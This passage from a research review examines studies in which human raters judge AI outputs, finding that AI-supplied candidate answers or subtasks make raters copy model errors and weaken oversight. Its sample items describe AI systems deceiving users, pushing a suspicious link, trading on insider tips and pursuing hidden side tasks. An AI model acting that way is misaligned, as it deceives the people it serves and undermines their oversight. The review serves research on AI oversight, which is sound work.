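| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points | 0.213 |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the table shows only a missing benefit, which does not prove that raters mirrored the AI's errors. On the items the AI got wrong, raters who saw the candidates did no worse than unaided raters and may have done slightly better. They adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on those items, but the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and unaided raters might have made many of the same mistakes. The gains are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 5.8 to 29.0 points and −2.2 to 12.7 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

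In the other kind of help, the model split each item into about nine smaller questions. Raters helped with those on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined the answers. This worked fairly well on questions that need several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour.

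### A larger test with revised help

Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of help and tested them on 3,957 items with 416 raters. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an assistant's message was deceptive and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item without help and three rated it with each kind of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

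For the first kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, with a reason for each. Shi and colleagues shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence, which matters because Xu and colleagues had noticed that raters tended to favour the first suggestion. For the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into subtasks and explained how each related to the overall question. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

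Without help, the raters scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. The oracle ceiling was 78.0%. Help changed the raters' overall score only slightly, to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks, which is a little above Gemini's 63.4%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

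Combining these figures gives the following results per 100 items:

| | Sonnet and unaided raters | Sonnet and raters with candidate answers | Gemini and unaided raters | Gemini and raters with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| Only the AI right | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Only the raters right | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Neither right | 22.0 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
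| Oracle ceiling | 78.0 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Raters with help supplied about 40% fewer of the corrections that the model needed, and their errors became much more like the model's.

The kind of mistake matters for safety, as well as the number. On detailed plans for a household robot, help made raters better at approving safe plans but worse at rejecting unsafe ones. Without help, they rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

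### How raters missed correct answers

Offering raters several candidates rarely helped them notice when the model's first choice was wrong, though that was its purpose. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% when judging which reply a user had preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

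The explanations may have given away the ranking that the researchers had hidden. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly judged the second message deceptive. Sonnet put 95% on "not deceptive" and described the message as truthful, but introduced the correct answer with "one could argue", so a rater could tell which answer it favoured without seeing the percentages. Two of the three raters who saw these candidate answers chose the wrong one.

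The subtasks failed differently. They were meant to direct people to the parts the model couldn't do, but Gemini filled in 96% of them on the questions about cultural knowledge. In 86.5% of those sessions it left nothing blank, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Sometimes the subtasks just repeated the model's preference as smaller questions. For one pair of replies, Gemini generated two subtasks, which reply gave more empathetic validation and which was better overall, and filled in "Option B" for both. All three raters given these subtasks chose B, although the user and all three unaided raters had preferred A.

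Not every failure came from copying. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. The three raters each started from a different fact that the model had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

### Choosing between the raters and the model

Shi and colleagues tested three main routing rules. The first used whichever answer came with more confidence. The second used the raters' answer when the model's confidence fell below a cutoff. The third used both confidence scores to predict how likely each answer was to be right. They applied the rules to 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below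 that of the raters or the model alone, whichever was better.

That comparison is demanding because the better source differs between datasets, and a developer may not know which it will be. Over all 3,163 test items, a rule that chose between Sonnet and unaided raters based on the consistency of their answers scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for the raters. The rule achieved complementarity, but its gain over Sonnet was less than a tenth of the 12 points that perfect choices would have added.

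The confidence scores were too weak to do much better, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the raters. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration overall but didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also failed where corrections mattered most: on 39 unsafe robot tasks that raters correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked it. The rule settled ties in the model's favour, so it never chose the raters when all the model's answers agreed.

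The content of a question might be a better guide than confidence to whether people or the AI should answer it. Xu and colleagues noticed that people could correct the AI on facts that a single search would settle, while the AI was better at questions that linked several facts. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like this into instructions for a language model that assigned each question to people or AI. On average, this method scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

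They also found new patterns. When Sonnet marked more than one answer to a cultural question as true, raters were right in 96 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 23. When it marked exactly one answer as true, Sonnet was right in 133 and raters in 20. A rule based on this would do well on that dataset, but perhaps only because 93% of its questions have exactly one true answer.

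### When copied errors came with more confidence

With subtasks, people's misjudgement of themselves and their tendency to repeat the AI's mistakes reinforced each other. Raters who used subtasks reported higher confidence than unaided raters, so a rule that preferred the more confident source selected their answers more often. But they were less accurate on the items where the model needed correcting. The combined score was 0.5 points lower than with unaided raters, although the 95% interval (−1.7 to 0.6) includes zero. The income experiments raised the same concern, because people's confidence moved towards the AI's without any gain in accuracy.

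Help also lost most of its advantage once a rule combined the raters' answers with the model's. The rule already used the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so raters who had learned that answer from the model added little. The losses on items the model got wrong were harder to remove. On Sonnet's wrong items, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had seen candidates than with unaided raters. For subtasks and Gemini, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

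Low confidence didn't always prevent errors either. In one transcript, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three unaided raters chose the correct label, "not deceptive". All three who saw Sonnet's candidates chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the unaided raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a cutoff rule to hand the item to people, but that would have produced the correct label only from the unaided raters.

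### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues collected the ratings with and without help in separate studies and have no record that people were assigned to them at random, so the groups may have differed. On the robot tasks, the unaided results come from only 11 people, compared with 43 for subtasks. But a difference in skill can't easily explain the main pattern, which is that the groups with help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. A weaker group should do worse on every kind of item. Individual raters showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on taking the most common of three answers.

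Small details of method can change such comparisons. At first, some unaided groups had more than twice as many votes per item as the groups with help, which made the unaided groups look more accurate. On the cultural questions, the software also discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from raters with subtasks. The researchers corrected both problems before reporting their results.

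Another weakness is that the models that helped raters differed slightly from the benchmarked models. On two of the eight datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web and the assistants could not. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy when raters saw candidate answers to factual questions that called for a search. Because of this mismatch, raters also sometimes copied mistakes that the benchmarked model didn't make. Because only Sonnet supplied candidates and only Gemini supplied subtasks, the study can't show which kind of help is worse.

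Some of the "correct" answers are doubtful too. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used transcripts in which an AI agent had a hidden task alongside its official one. The labels depend on whether the agent completed the hidden task, so a rater who notices a failed attempt is marked wrong. Raters judging the replies didn't see the earlier conversation, which the original user had in mind when choosing.

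The raters in all three studies were not experts in the subjects they judged. People with more relevant knowledge might correct more of the models' errors and rely on them less, as some experienced radiologists did. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. The near tie between raters and models is therefore weak evidence of how the two compare on AI oversight in general.

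### Replacing raters with a second model

A second model may be a poor replacement for human raters even if it is as accurate and cheaper, because its errors may overlap more with the first model's. On the test items, unaided raters' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with either model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Choosing perfectly between the raters and a model would have scored 78.1% with Gemini and 79.1% with Sonnet, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between the two models. Although the raters were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

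A developer should therefore check which errors a replacement would catch as well as how often it is right. But different errors are not enough by themselves. The counts from Xu and colleagues give an error correlation of only 0.28, lower than in the later study, yet the opportunity was also smaller because their raters were much less accurate and had fewer correct answers to offer. Stronger models would probably shrink the opportunity further, as Agarwal and colleagues calculated when they substituted a newer model in their fact-checking experiment.

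The advantage of human raters is still mostly potential, because the routing rules captured so little of it. The comparison also covers only two models, and models whose training differed more might share fewer mistakes.

Help from a model can remove even that potential. When raters had candidate answers or subtasks from a model, the correlation between their errors and the model's rose to 0.62 or 0.68, about as high as between the two models. A developer who keeps human raters because they make different mistakes would do better to collect at least some ratings without showing them AI answers. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without a verdict, or asking for a judgement before showing any advice, but they tested neither. Of the kinds of help that improved accuracy in these studies, the search results and quotations used by Jain and colleagues seem most likely to preserve people's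 own corrections, though the evidence so far covers only fact-checking.
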